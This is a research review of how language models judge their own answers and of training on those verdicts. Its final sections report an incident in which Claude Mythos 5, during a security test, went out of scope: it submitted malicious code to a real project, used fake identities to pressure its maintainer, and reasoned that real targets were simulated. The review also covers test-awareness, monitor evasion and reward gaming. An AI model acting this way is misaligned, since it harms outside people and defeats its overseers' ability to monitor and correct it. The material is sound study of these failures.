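The two studies tested five of the same base models on GSM8K. This table compares their gains in percentage points:

| Model | Choosing one of four answers | Filtering by written score | Filtering by probability of "Correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | −0.6 | +0.3 | +2.2 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.0 | +1.0 | +3.2 |
| Llama-2 70B | +2.2 | +3.4 | +4.9 |
| Llama-3 8B | −3.6 | +2.1 | +5.3 |
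| Llama-3 70B | +1.1 | +2.6 | +4.5 |

The two largest models gain a few points in both studies. Song and colleagues could detect small gains more easily because they averaged over 128 answers per question, while Jiang and colleagues compared one chosen answer with one random answer. Judging answers one at a time may also be easier than comparing four long solutions in a single prompt. But Song and colleagues reported results at the best-performing thresholds, which makes their gains look somewhat larger.

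So a model's single choice among a few answers is unreliable, but its verdicts can still contain a little useful information on average. But both studies measure gains over a randomly sampled answer, and taking the most common answer also tends to beat a random one, without using any verdicts.

### Finding answers that both roles support

The consensus game of Jacob and colleagues combines the generator's and the validator's probabilities without training. The generator is randomly assigned to give a right or a wrong answer and picks one from a fixed list. The validator sees only the answer and predicts which kind the generator was assigned. Both score a point if the prediction is correct, so they do best when they agree on which answers count as right.

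They could also do this by agreeing on something false. If the question is where Barack Obama was born, they would win every round by treating "Nairobi" as right and "Honolulu" as wrong. Jacob and colleagues prevent this by penalizing both players for moving away from the model's initial probabilities. After many rounds, the generator's probability of offering y as a right answer is proportional to

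initial probability of y × exp(v / 2λ)

Here v is the validator's average probability that y is right, and λ is the strength of the penalty. The paper sets λ to 0.1, so an answer with a v of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one with a v of 0.1. The validator adjusts to the generator in a similar way.

The generator's initial probabilities already include a correction much like that of Rodriguez and colleagues, based on separate prompts for right and wrong answers. The table shows how accurately LLaMA-13B, a 2023 model, chose among the options on five tests with each method.

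| Test | Raw generator | Corrected generator | Validator | Consensus game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 41.7% | 41.7% | 41.9% | 45.1% |
| Easy science (ARC-Easy) | 71.2% | 73.0% | 65.0% | 76.4% |
| Hard science (ARC-Challenge) | 51.9% | 59.3% | 48.5% | 61.4% |
| Middle-school reading (RACE) | 60.1% | 64.8% | 58.3% | 68.6% |
| High-school reading (RACE) | 47.9% | 58.9% | 55.1% | 62.8% |

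On hard science and high-school reading, the correction alone provides about three-quarters of the improvement, which supports the view that much of the conflict between answers and verdicts is an artifact of measurement. But the game improves on the corrected generator in every row, even on easy science, where the validator is less accurate than the generator. A weaker validator can therefore add information if its mistakes differ from the generator's.

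On GSM8K, the game added almost nothing to a majority vote. With 20 sampled solutions per problem, LLaMA-13B scored 22.5% by majority vote and 23.0% with the game, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. Greedy decoding scored 14.9%, so nearly all of the improvement over it came from sampling many solutions and taking the most common answer.

### Majority votes and combined validators

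Verdicts from a different model sometimes beat a majority vote. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) had one model choose among another's answers to questions about videos. On one benchmark, the model's choices scored 87.2%, compared with 79.2% for a majority vote. On another, where the majority vote scored 91%, the model's choices scored 3.3 points lower.

Combining several imperfect validators can work better than using one. When Song and colleagues kept only the answers that passed all three of the scoring methods they combined, Qwen-2 72B gained 3.7 points, compared with at most 2.5 for any single method. Saad-Falcon and colleagues' system, Weaver, combined verdicts from 33 language-model judges and reward models (models trained to score answers), most of them different from the generator.

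Weaver gives more weight to accurate validators, and estimates their accuracy mostly from how often they agree. In a simplified example, suppose that half the answers are right and three validators make independent errors. Validators 1 and 2 agree on 74% of answers, 1 and 3 on 58%, and 2 and 3 on 56%. If aᵢ is the accuracy of validator i, then for each pair

2 × agreement − 1 = (2aᵢ − 1) × (2aⱼ − 1)

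Solving the three equations gives accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60%, assuming each validator is better than chance. If the most accurate validator accepts an answer and the other two reject it, a majority vote rejects it. Weighting each verdict by the log-odds that it is correct gives 2.2 for accepting and 1.8 for rejecting, so the weighted vote accepts the answer.

With Llama 3.3 70B writing the answers, Weaver reached an average accuracy of 87.7% and beat a majority vote by 13.5%. This is close to the accuracy of o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, whose average the paper gives as 86.7% in one place and 88.2% in another. A smaller model trained to imitate the combined verdicts kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy with a tiny fraction of the compute.

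It is a strong assumption that validators err independently, because validators that share mistakes will agree often and look more accurate than they are. Weaver's gains are also little evidence of how well a model can judge its own answers, but they do show that Llama often sampled right answers that a majority vote failed to select.

### Judging answers to unsolved questions

Nie and colleagues built validators for questions that have no answer key, such as the 500 unsolved questions in their UQ benchmark, which come from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. They tested the validators on Humanity's Last Exam, which does have an answer key.

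On the exam, models judged answers more accurately than they answered questions, and this gap grew as models improved. But OpenAI's o3, which answered about 20% of the questions correctly, judged only 65% of other models' answers correctly, when rejecting every answer would have scored roughly 80%.

A more detailed comparison used 500 answers from five models. The paper's figures imply that 65 of them (13%) were correct. The three-stage check in the table tests whether the answer fits the question, whether it contains factual or logical errors, and whether it is correct.

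| Validator | Verdict accuracy | Share of accepted answers that were right | Share of right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple prompt | 21.6% | 13.3% | 90.8% |
| o3, simple prompt | 58.1% | 20.7% | 78.5% |
| o3, three-stage check | 81.7% | 31.0% | 34.4% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both accepting after three stages | 85.4% | 40.0% | 24.6% |
| Rejects everything | 87.0% | – | 0% |

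Even the best validator was less accurate than one that rejected everything. Filtering with the best validator would still raise the share of right answers from 13% to 40%, a selection gain of 27 points, but it would discard 49 of the 65 right answers. Claude with a simple prompt accepted nearly everything, so filtering with it would barely raise that share.

Nie and colleagues also found that models that were better at answering questions did not always judge answers more accurately. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered more questions correctly than o3 but judged less accurately with a simple prompt. With the three-stage check, o3-mini judged less accurately than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although it was better at answering. This second result may mostly reflect a difference in strictness, since o3-mini still accepted about three-quarters of the answers.

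On the unsolved questions, 144 answers passed the three-stage check. When the paper came out, people had checked 91 of these and judged only 10 correct. A common mistake, which the validator missed, was citing references that do not exist.

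## Training a model on its own verdicts

Choosing among answers means sampling and judging several of them for every question. Developers can avoid this cost by training the model to produce the kinds of answers it would have chosen. The usual loop has three steps:

1. The model writes several answers to each prompt.
2. The same model judges them.
3. Developers train the model on the results, then often repeat the loop with the new model.

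### What the training does to the answers

In the simplest version, rejection sampling, developers train the model only on the answers it accepted. If this worked perfectly, the new model would never write the rejected answers, and the accepted ones would become proportionally more likely. In the earlier example of 100 answers, the new model would be 82% accurate, the same as with filtering.

Another version uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l. A common method is *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which minimizes

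loss = −log σ( β × log [π(w) / π₀(w)] − β × log [π(l) / π₀(l)] )

Here π₀ is the original model's probability for an answer and π is the new model's. The loss falls as w gains probability relative to l. A larger β keeps the new model closer to the original.

Reinforcement learning can use the validator's score r directly, with a similar penalty for moving away from the original model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, give the ideal result:

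π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Suppose the right answer has a probability of 40% and a score of 1, and the only wrong answer has a score of 0. The right answer's probability rises to 52% if β is 2 and to 83% if β is 0.5. An answer that the original model would never write still has a probability of zero, however highly the validator rates it.

### Self-rewarding models

Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) was an earlier method that used a model's criticism of its own harmful answers. The model wrote an answer, criticized it using a written principle, and revised it. Anthropic then trained the model on the revisions. The model also chose between pairs of answers, and Anthropic used these choices to train a separate reward model, which guided reinforcement learning.

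That reward model stayed fixed while the generator changed. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) instead used the latest version of the model as the validator in each round. The researchers first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of scoring answers, selected so that the scores matched human rankings. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each three times. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair for DPO.

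| Measure | Human data only | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Verdicts that match human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Answer length, relative to the first column | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

The win rate doubled, but GPT-4 picked the winners and may have favored longer answers. In a small blind test, the researchers also increasingly preferred the later models' answers. The models did not improve at mathematics, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that the training mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. They report that training helped when it used pairs of higher- and lower-scoring answers, but not when it used high-scoring answers alone.

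Most of the validator's improvement came from the human-ranked examples, which raised its score from 65.1% to 78.7%. The two rounds that followed added only three points.

### Training the validator too

If the answers improve faster than the verdicts, the validator may no longer be able to tell good answers from better ones. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) therefore adds a step in which the model compares two of its verdicts on the same answer and picks the more accurate one. DPO then trains the model on these pairs of verdicts as well as on pairs of answers.

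The experiment started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had a win rate of 22.9% and agreed with GPT-4's choices between answers 56.0% of the time. The table compares training on answers alone with training on answers and verdicts. Training on verdicts took place only in the first two rounds. The win rates are adjusted for length.

| Round | Win rate: answers only | Win rate: answers and verdicts | Agreement with GPT-4: answers only | Agreement with GPT-4: answers and verdicts |
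|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% | 52.7% | 55.1% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% | 55.7% | 58.6% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% | 53.0% | 57.4% |

The answers clearly improved under both methods. The evidence that the verdicts improved is weak, because agreement rose only from 56.0% to 57.4% on a test of 170 pairs, a difference of two or three pairs.

Training also made the validator more lenient. When the model compared two verdicts with different scores, it picked the one with the higher score 63% of the time before training and 98% of the time after one round. After two rounds, the average score the validator gave had risen from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, even though all the answers in this test came from the original model.

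### Sharpening

A model can improve without learning anything from outside. Huang and colleagues explain this as *sharpening*, in which training moves probability onto answers that the model already rates highly. The model could have found these answers by sampling many times and choosing the best, but after training it can produce them without the repeated sampling.

Their theory uses the log probability of the whole answer as the score, so there is no judging question. The ideal result is then

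π(y) is proportional to π₀(y)^(1 + 1/β)

This resembles lowering the temperature, but it applies to whole answers instead of single tokens. In the earlier example where greedy decoding failed, the right answer had a probability of 0.4 and two wrong answers had 0.3 each. With a β of 0.5, the exponent is 3 and the right answer's probability rises to 0.54. Greedy decoding now finds it, as it always does when one answer has more than half of the probability.

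Sharpening can also make a model worse. Suppose the answer with a 40% probability is wrong, and the other two are different wordings of the right answer. The same training raises the wrong answer's probability to 54% and lowers the right answer's total probability from 60% to 46%.

Huang and colleagues' main theorem is that, in the worst case, any sharpening method that only samples answers and reads their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows in proportion to a quantity C. C is the average, over prompts, of 1 divided by the probability of the most probable answer. If that probability is always 1 in 1,000, C is 1,000. Training on the best of N answers comes close to this minimum number of samples. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can avoid the dependence on C for some kinds of model, if the most probable answer is clearly more probable than the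 next.

The result for best-of-N training assumes that the new model can represent the distribution of selected answers and that training finds the best fit. It shows that training can reach the most probable answer, but not that this answer is good. In Stahlberg and Byrne's translation model, the most probable answer was often an empty string.

In experiments, the assumption often held. Huang and colleagues sampled 50 answers per prompt and trained on the most probable one. This raised the greedy accuracy of Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, by a relative 19% on competition mathematics, 12% on logic questions and 2% on GSM8K. These figures somewhat overstate the gains because they come from the best point during training.

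*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies repeated rounds of training in which each new model's log probabilities become the next round's reward. In an idealized case with a β of 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. Three rounds turn a 60–40 split between two answers into 96–4, regardless of which answer is correct.

### When a judge is easier to learn

Sharpening explains how a model can make better use of its own scores, but not why judging might be easier to learn than generating. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) study this question in training on human preferences. Developers can train a generator directly on pairs of answers that people have ranked, or they can train a reward model on the pairs and then train the generator on new answers that the reward model has rated. The second method usually works better, even though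 the reward model's ratings add no information beyond what was in the pairs and the starting model.

Swamy and colleagues proved that the two methods should give the same result if the generator and reward model can represent the same preferences and training finds the exact optimum. They then compared the methods on summarizing online posts, using the same starting model, data and optimizer. The method with the reward model still had a win rate about 10 to 12 points higher.

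Their explanation is that a good judge of summaries is simpler than a good writer of them, so training needs fewer examples to find one. Reinforcement learning then searches only the generators that are best according to some simple judge, while direct training searches all generators. They prove that reinforcement learning is equivalent to direct training restricted to this smaller set, if the models can represent the solutions exactly.

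If this is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is no simpler than writing. They tested this in two ways:

- **Two-word summaries.** Writing becomes almost as simple as judging. The reward model improved the win rate by about one point at most.
- **Overlap with a reference summary.** A judge now has to know the reference text, and a writer who knew it could just copy it. The reward model brought no improvement, although further direct training brought a little, so the scores had not reached their ceiling.

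These results fit the prediction well, but they come from one kind of task and fairly small models. Both tests also replaced the human preferences with automatic ones, so the relative difficulty was not the only thing that changed. The results support the view that answering and judging develop separately, since the models learned one faster than the other from the same data, but they do not show that a model's verdicts are useful before anyone has trained it to judge.

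### Majority votes as a reward

Mathematics allows an even simpler reward based on whether a solution agrees with the model's other solutions. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 solutions to each problem. Every solution with the most common final answer earned a reward of 1, and the rest earned 0.

Training the model on its own verdicts roughly doubled its accuracy, at the peak, on competition problems that were not in its training data. With two of the three training sets, the model did about as well as one trained with the answer key. The third set, DAPO, contained 17,398 mostly harder problems. On this set, the model reached about 75% of the accuracy of one trained with the answer key. Its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. After 1,200 steps, it responded to every problem with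 incoherent text followed by the answer 1.

The collapse happened because the reward depends only on agreement. The reward jumped as accuracy fell, since a model that gives the same answer to every problem always agrees with itself and earns the maximum reward.

Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to delay or avoid the collapse. Training on the easiest third of the problems prevented it for at least three passes through the data. Stopping training at the right moment also worked, but choosing that moment required some problems with known answers. A third method, training on the original model's majority answers without ever updating them, was stable and gave about the same accuracy. This suggests that the original model's votes already contained most of the useful information.

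### Learning to satisfy the validator

The same thing can happen more gradually with ordinary verdicts. The earlier validator accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Suppose it always accepts five of the 40 wrong answers because they are very persuasive, and accepts 20% of the other 35. Each round, the validator judges every answer afresh, and the model learns to reproduce the accepted answers in exactly their new proportions.

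| Rounds of training | Right answers | Answers the validator accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 66% |
| 1 | 82% | 83% |
| 3 | 89% | 91% |
| 10 | 81% | 92% |
| 20 | 59% | 94% |

At first, training mostly removes ordinary mistakes. Once these are gone, persuasive mistakes spread, because the validator accepts them slightly more often than correct answers. The acceptance rate keeps rising, so developers who looked only at the verdicts would not notice that accuracy was falling.

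A real model could go wrong faster, since it can also generate new answers that its validator scores too highly. If the validator is also being trained, it can become more lenient, as in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*. Even without a collapse, the model may stop improving. Song and colleagues found that the gains from selection nearly vanished within two or three rounds.

### Optimizing consistency directly

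Self-rewarding training uses consistency to improve answers. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should also train for consistency itself. Ordinary training scores each response separately, so it can miss failures that appear only when comparing responses. For example, a model may change its answer to a factual question when the user states an opinion, and each answer may look reasonable on its own.

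Their general objective is to maximize the expected value of

φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ)

where the x's are related prompts, the y's are the model's responses, and φ measures how well the responses fit together. For a question and its paraphrase, φ might be 0 if the two answers agree and −1 if they conflict. If one prompt asks the model to judge its answer to another, the objective can cover training on verdicts, including methods such as consistency fine-tuning and FLORA.

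The main argument for this approach is that people can often say how responses should relate to each other without knowing which response is right. Pres and colleagues also argue that checking whether two answers conflict is easier for a model than writing consistent ones.

The objection is that a consistently wrong model also gives φ its maximum value, so training can remove a conflict by making the validator accept a wrong answer. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model might also avoid contradictions by becoming uselessly cautious. They recommend adding φ to an ordinary training objective:

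ordinary objective + λ × expected φ

The constant λ sets how much consistency counts. The weighting helps only if the ordinary objective penalizes the mistakes that consistency would otherwise preserve. Pres and colleagues also cite work by Africa and Mani (2026) in which consistency training amplified sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users, in models built to study the problem. Mancoridis and Hitzig's link between consistency and repeated medical mistakes also suggests that consistency can preserve errors, but it is much weaker evidence.

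### What an improvement shows

If training a model on its own verdicts improves its answers, and no new information comes from elsewhere, the verdicts must have contained information that the answers did not use. But it is hard to rule out information from elsewhere. Yuan and colleagues, for example, trained the validator on human rankings, used prompts written by another model, and relied on Claude 2's judgments to decide when to stop training.

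Even when training uses no outside help, the unused information it draws on may not come from a separate ability to judge. Huang and colleagues used only the generator's own probabilities, and Shafayat and colleagues used only its most common answers, so neither method asked the model for a verdict. Their gains fit the sampling explanation that a single output is a poor guide to what the generator can do.

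A stronger test would be to train three copies of a model on the same sampled answers. One copy would learn from the model's verdicts, another from its majority votes, and the third from verdicts shuffled at random among the answers to each question. If the first copy did best on new questions, the verdicts would contain useful information that the votes don't. But the model might have that information only when it reads a finished answer.

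## When a model's judgment of conduct differs from its conduct

Besides judging whether an answer is correct, a validator can judge whether the same model should take an action, such as changing a file or contacting a stranger. Li and colleagues' harmful-question task came close to this, but their models only wrote replies.

Questions about conduct often have no agreed correct answer, because people disagree about norms. Researchers can still measure how often a model's verdicts match its actions, but usually not whether one is more accurate than the other. Some verdicts do depend on facts that researchers can check, such as whether the person an action would harm exists. It is also harder to reproduce the situation in which the model acted when asking for its verdict. An agent may act after hours of work, with its plans and failed attempts still in its context, while the question asking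 it to judge the action may be one sentence long. If the model then condemns something it has done, it may have acted and judged in response to different situations.

### Stated values and chosen actions

A simple test is to ask a model about a value and then have it choose between actions. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) tested seven models on 56 values, such as loyalty and social power, in 132 scenarios, each combining a country with a topic, such as work in India. In one task, the models rated how much they agreed with each value. In the other, they chose between two first-person descriptions of behavior, one expressing the value and one rejecting it. The researchers averaged the responses to eight wordings of each task.

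| Model | Agreement | Supported the value, chose the action rejecting it | Opposed the value, chose the action expressing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.8% | 626 | 427 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 85.3% | 802 | 284 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.0% | 903 | 203 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.5% | 415 | 729 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 83.9% | 497 | 695 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B version) | 83.7% | 789 | 413 |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.8% | 36 | 1,385 |

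Shen and colleagues describe the misalignment as substantial, and their main score runs from only 0.18 for GPT-3.5 to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. It looks much worse than the agreement rates because it ignores every case in which a model supported a value both times:

score = 2 × both oppose / (2 × both oppose + conflicts)

The agreement rates, however, overstate the models' consistency, because models support most of the values and their answers would often match by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.47 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.14 for GPT-3.5. The paper's figures also imply that GPT-3.5 chose the action expressing the value about 97% of the time, almost regardless of whether it supported the value. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama tended the other way, more often supporting a value but choosing the action that rejected it.

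Flaws in the test probably explain some of the conflicts. A language model wrote the actions, and human reviewers judged only 88% of a sample of 90 to be correct, so the rate of faulty options may be close to the rate of conflict. A model might also choose an action for reasons unrelated to the value being tested. For example, one option that counted as support for social power described someone who delegates tasks and keeps a team to its deadlines, which a model might choose because it is good management. Both tasks were also questionnaires, so no model carried out the actions it chose.

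Shen and colleagues did not train the models to remove the conflicts. Pres and colleagues point out that training can remove them by changing either how a model describes its behavior or the behavior itself. Both changes increase agreement, but a model that learns to describe its harmful behavior accurately is more predictable without being any less harmful.

### An attack on a real software project

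In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a "capture-the-flag" challenge, in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data, the flag, from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations.

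In the most serious run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says this caused no real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that the code was never accepted and quotes Anthropic calling the behavior "a severe form of dishonesty".

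Mythos 5 referred to the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that when AISI disclosed the incident in August, it did not yet know at what point the model had understood that its actions were real.

### Replaying the attack with corrected facts

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. On long tasks, a model periodically summarizes its work so that it can continue from the summary instead of the full transcript. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "personas" and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer had no real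 connection to the exercise and that the attack would affect real people. They then used each edited summary in two ways:

- They let the model resume the task for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access supplied the results of its actions, so nothing it did had real effects.
- They asked the model directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting preparation as well as attempts. If its true rate of continuing were below 89%, the chance of getting 25 out of 25 would be less than 5%.

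The model had the same summary in both cases, so missing facts can't explain the difference. Resuming the task encouraged the model to carry out its attack plan, which was in the summary, while the direct question encouraged it to assess the target.

The researchers then added a section saying that the maintainer was real and out of scope, and that the model must not attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 runs, which Järviniemi and colleagues find concerning. The drop from 25 to three shows that text in the summary could change what the model did. An explicit order usually stopped the attack, while facts that the model could repeat when asked had not.

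Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in conditions where they said it would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depends partly on the question, though. When the researchers asked instead whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still showed a clear gap between judgment and conduct. Because the runs were the same, the other three models that attacked must have been less ready to say that the maintainer was real than that the attack would harm a real person, and those two judgments are hard to reconcile.

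### Reasons that favored the attack

In many attacks, the model's written reasoning didn't judge the attack, so the action contradicted no stated judgment. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of attacking runs included explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

When Mythos 5 did consider the possibility, it often decided, on poor arguments, that the target was staged. It inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human developers use such assistants. It also argued that the maintainer must be part of the challenge because the challenge had to be solvable, but this assumes that the attack was the intended solution.

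Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument and found them more often in Mythos 5's answers than in any other model's, including less capable models from Anthropic. All 15 kinds supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning", meaning the model favors conclusions that let it continue its task. That they all point the same way is weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer was real, and researchers compiling a list of bad arguments are more likely to notice those that lead to a false conclusion.

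Better evidence came from questioning Mythos 5 after every turn of the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications. As the attack went on, the model said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated and that attacking would help it complete the task. New evidence does not seem to explain the change. Claude Opus 5 reviewed the results of Mythos 5's actions without seeing its reasoning, and judged that they were evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, evidence for a link in one, and neither in six.

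The model's verdicts therefore agreed with its conduct more often during the attack, but only because the verdicts became less accurate. This happened without any training, but training a model for consistency risks the same result.

Such reasoning can also mislead people or programs that monitor a model. Anthropic investigated separate incidents in which Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic found that Claude had a similar bias towards treating targets as simulated, and concluded that its monitor would probably have missed one of the incidents because Claude's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

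### Newer models and suspicion of a test

To find out how common such attacks are, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 other simulated cybersecurity challenges. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge's scope, and the main reason it gave when it did not attack.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
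|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5's score of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mostly held back when an attack looked impractical. The rate for Opus 4.8 may be too low, since it ran out of context in 153 of its 200 runs.

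Anthropic's newer models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but suspicion that the test was about their alignment also appeared much more often in their runs. It appeared in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

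A rough calculation shows how much suspicion would have to explain. Let s be the share of runs in which a model suspects an alignment test, u its attack rate when it does not, and v its attack rate when it does. Then

attack rate = (1 − s) × u + s × v

If Mythos 5.1 attacked as often as Mythos 5 when it suspected nothing (60%) and never when it was suspicious, it would have to be suspicious in 99.5% of runs to get its attack rate down to 0.3%. So either it was suspicious in nearly every run, sometimes without writing that down, or something else also improved. The attack rate in runs without any sign of suspicion would help settle this.

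GPT-6 Astra instead stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. Believing that its target is fake may make a model more likely to attack, whereas believing that its alignment is being tested may make it less likely to, so researchers need to measure the two beliefs separately.

### Four ways to read the conflict

These results have several possible explanations, and more than one may be true. The simplest is that the model has different context during the task than when it is asked directly. To test this, researchers could require the model to write down whether each outside target is in scope before it acts, and keep that verdict in its context. If the attacks stopped, the model had probably not been making that judgment during the task. If it wrote that the target was real and attacked anyway, context would be a poor explanation. It might also write that the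 target was simulated. When Järviniemi and colleagues had Mythos 5 spend several turns investigating the maintainer, it never concluded that the maintainer was real, although other models usually did. But the investigation took place in a simulation, so it is unclear what the models should have concluded.

Another possibility is that the model treats the situation as staged but answers the direct question as if the situation were real. Only 9% of the replays showed Mythos 5 considering whether the results of its actions were simulated, which is evidence against this explanation. Researchers could test it further by making the simulations more realistic. That should reduce Mythos 5's attacks if it attacks because it thinks nothing is real, and increase newer models' attacks if they behave well because they suspect an alignment test.

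Competing training pressures could also produce the conflict. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have rewarded reasoning that lets a model finish its task, even when the reasoning is false, and that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long tasks. They acknowledge that their evidence is indirect, because they lack details of the training. One result counts against a simple version of this idea, in which the model only weighs success against harm. One of the 16 clarifications was that the attack would not reach the flag, and Mythos 5 continued anyway. Such a model should have stopped, though a trained habit of persisting might not depend on that calculation. A direct test would train two copies of a model identically, except that only one is rewarded for finishing tasks by going out of scope, and then compare each copy's verdicts with its actions.

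The remaining explanation is that the model judges the attack to be wrong while it is working, but the judgment doesn't change what it does. The replays can't establish this, because Järviniemi and colleagues relied on written reasoning and answers, which may not reveal everything that influences a model. Probes that detected the judgment just before the attack would be stronger evidence. If strengthening that signal then stopped the attack, the judgment had been present but too weak. If the probes found the judgment only after someone asked about the maintainer, the difference in context would be the better explanation.
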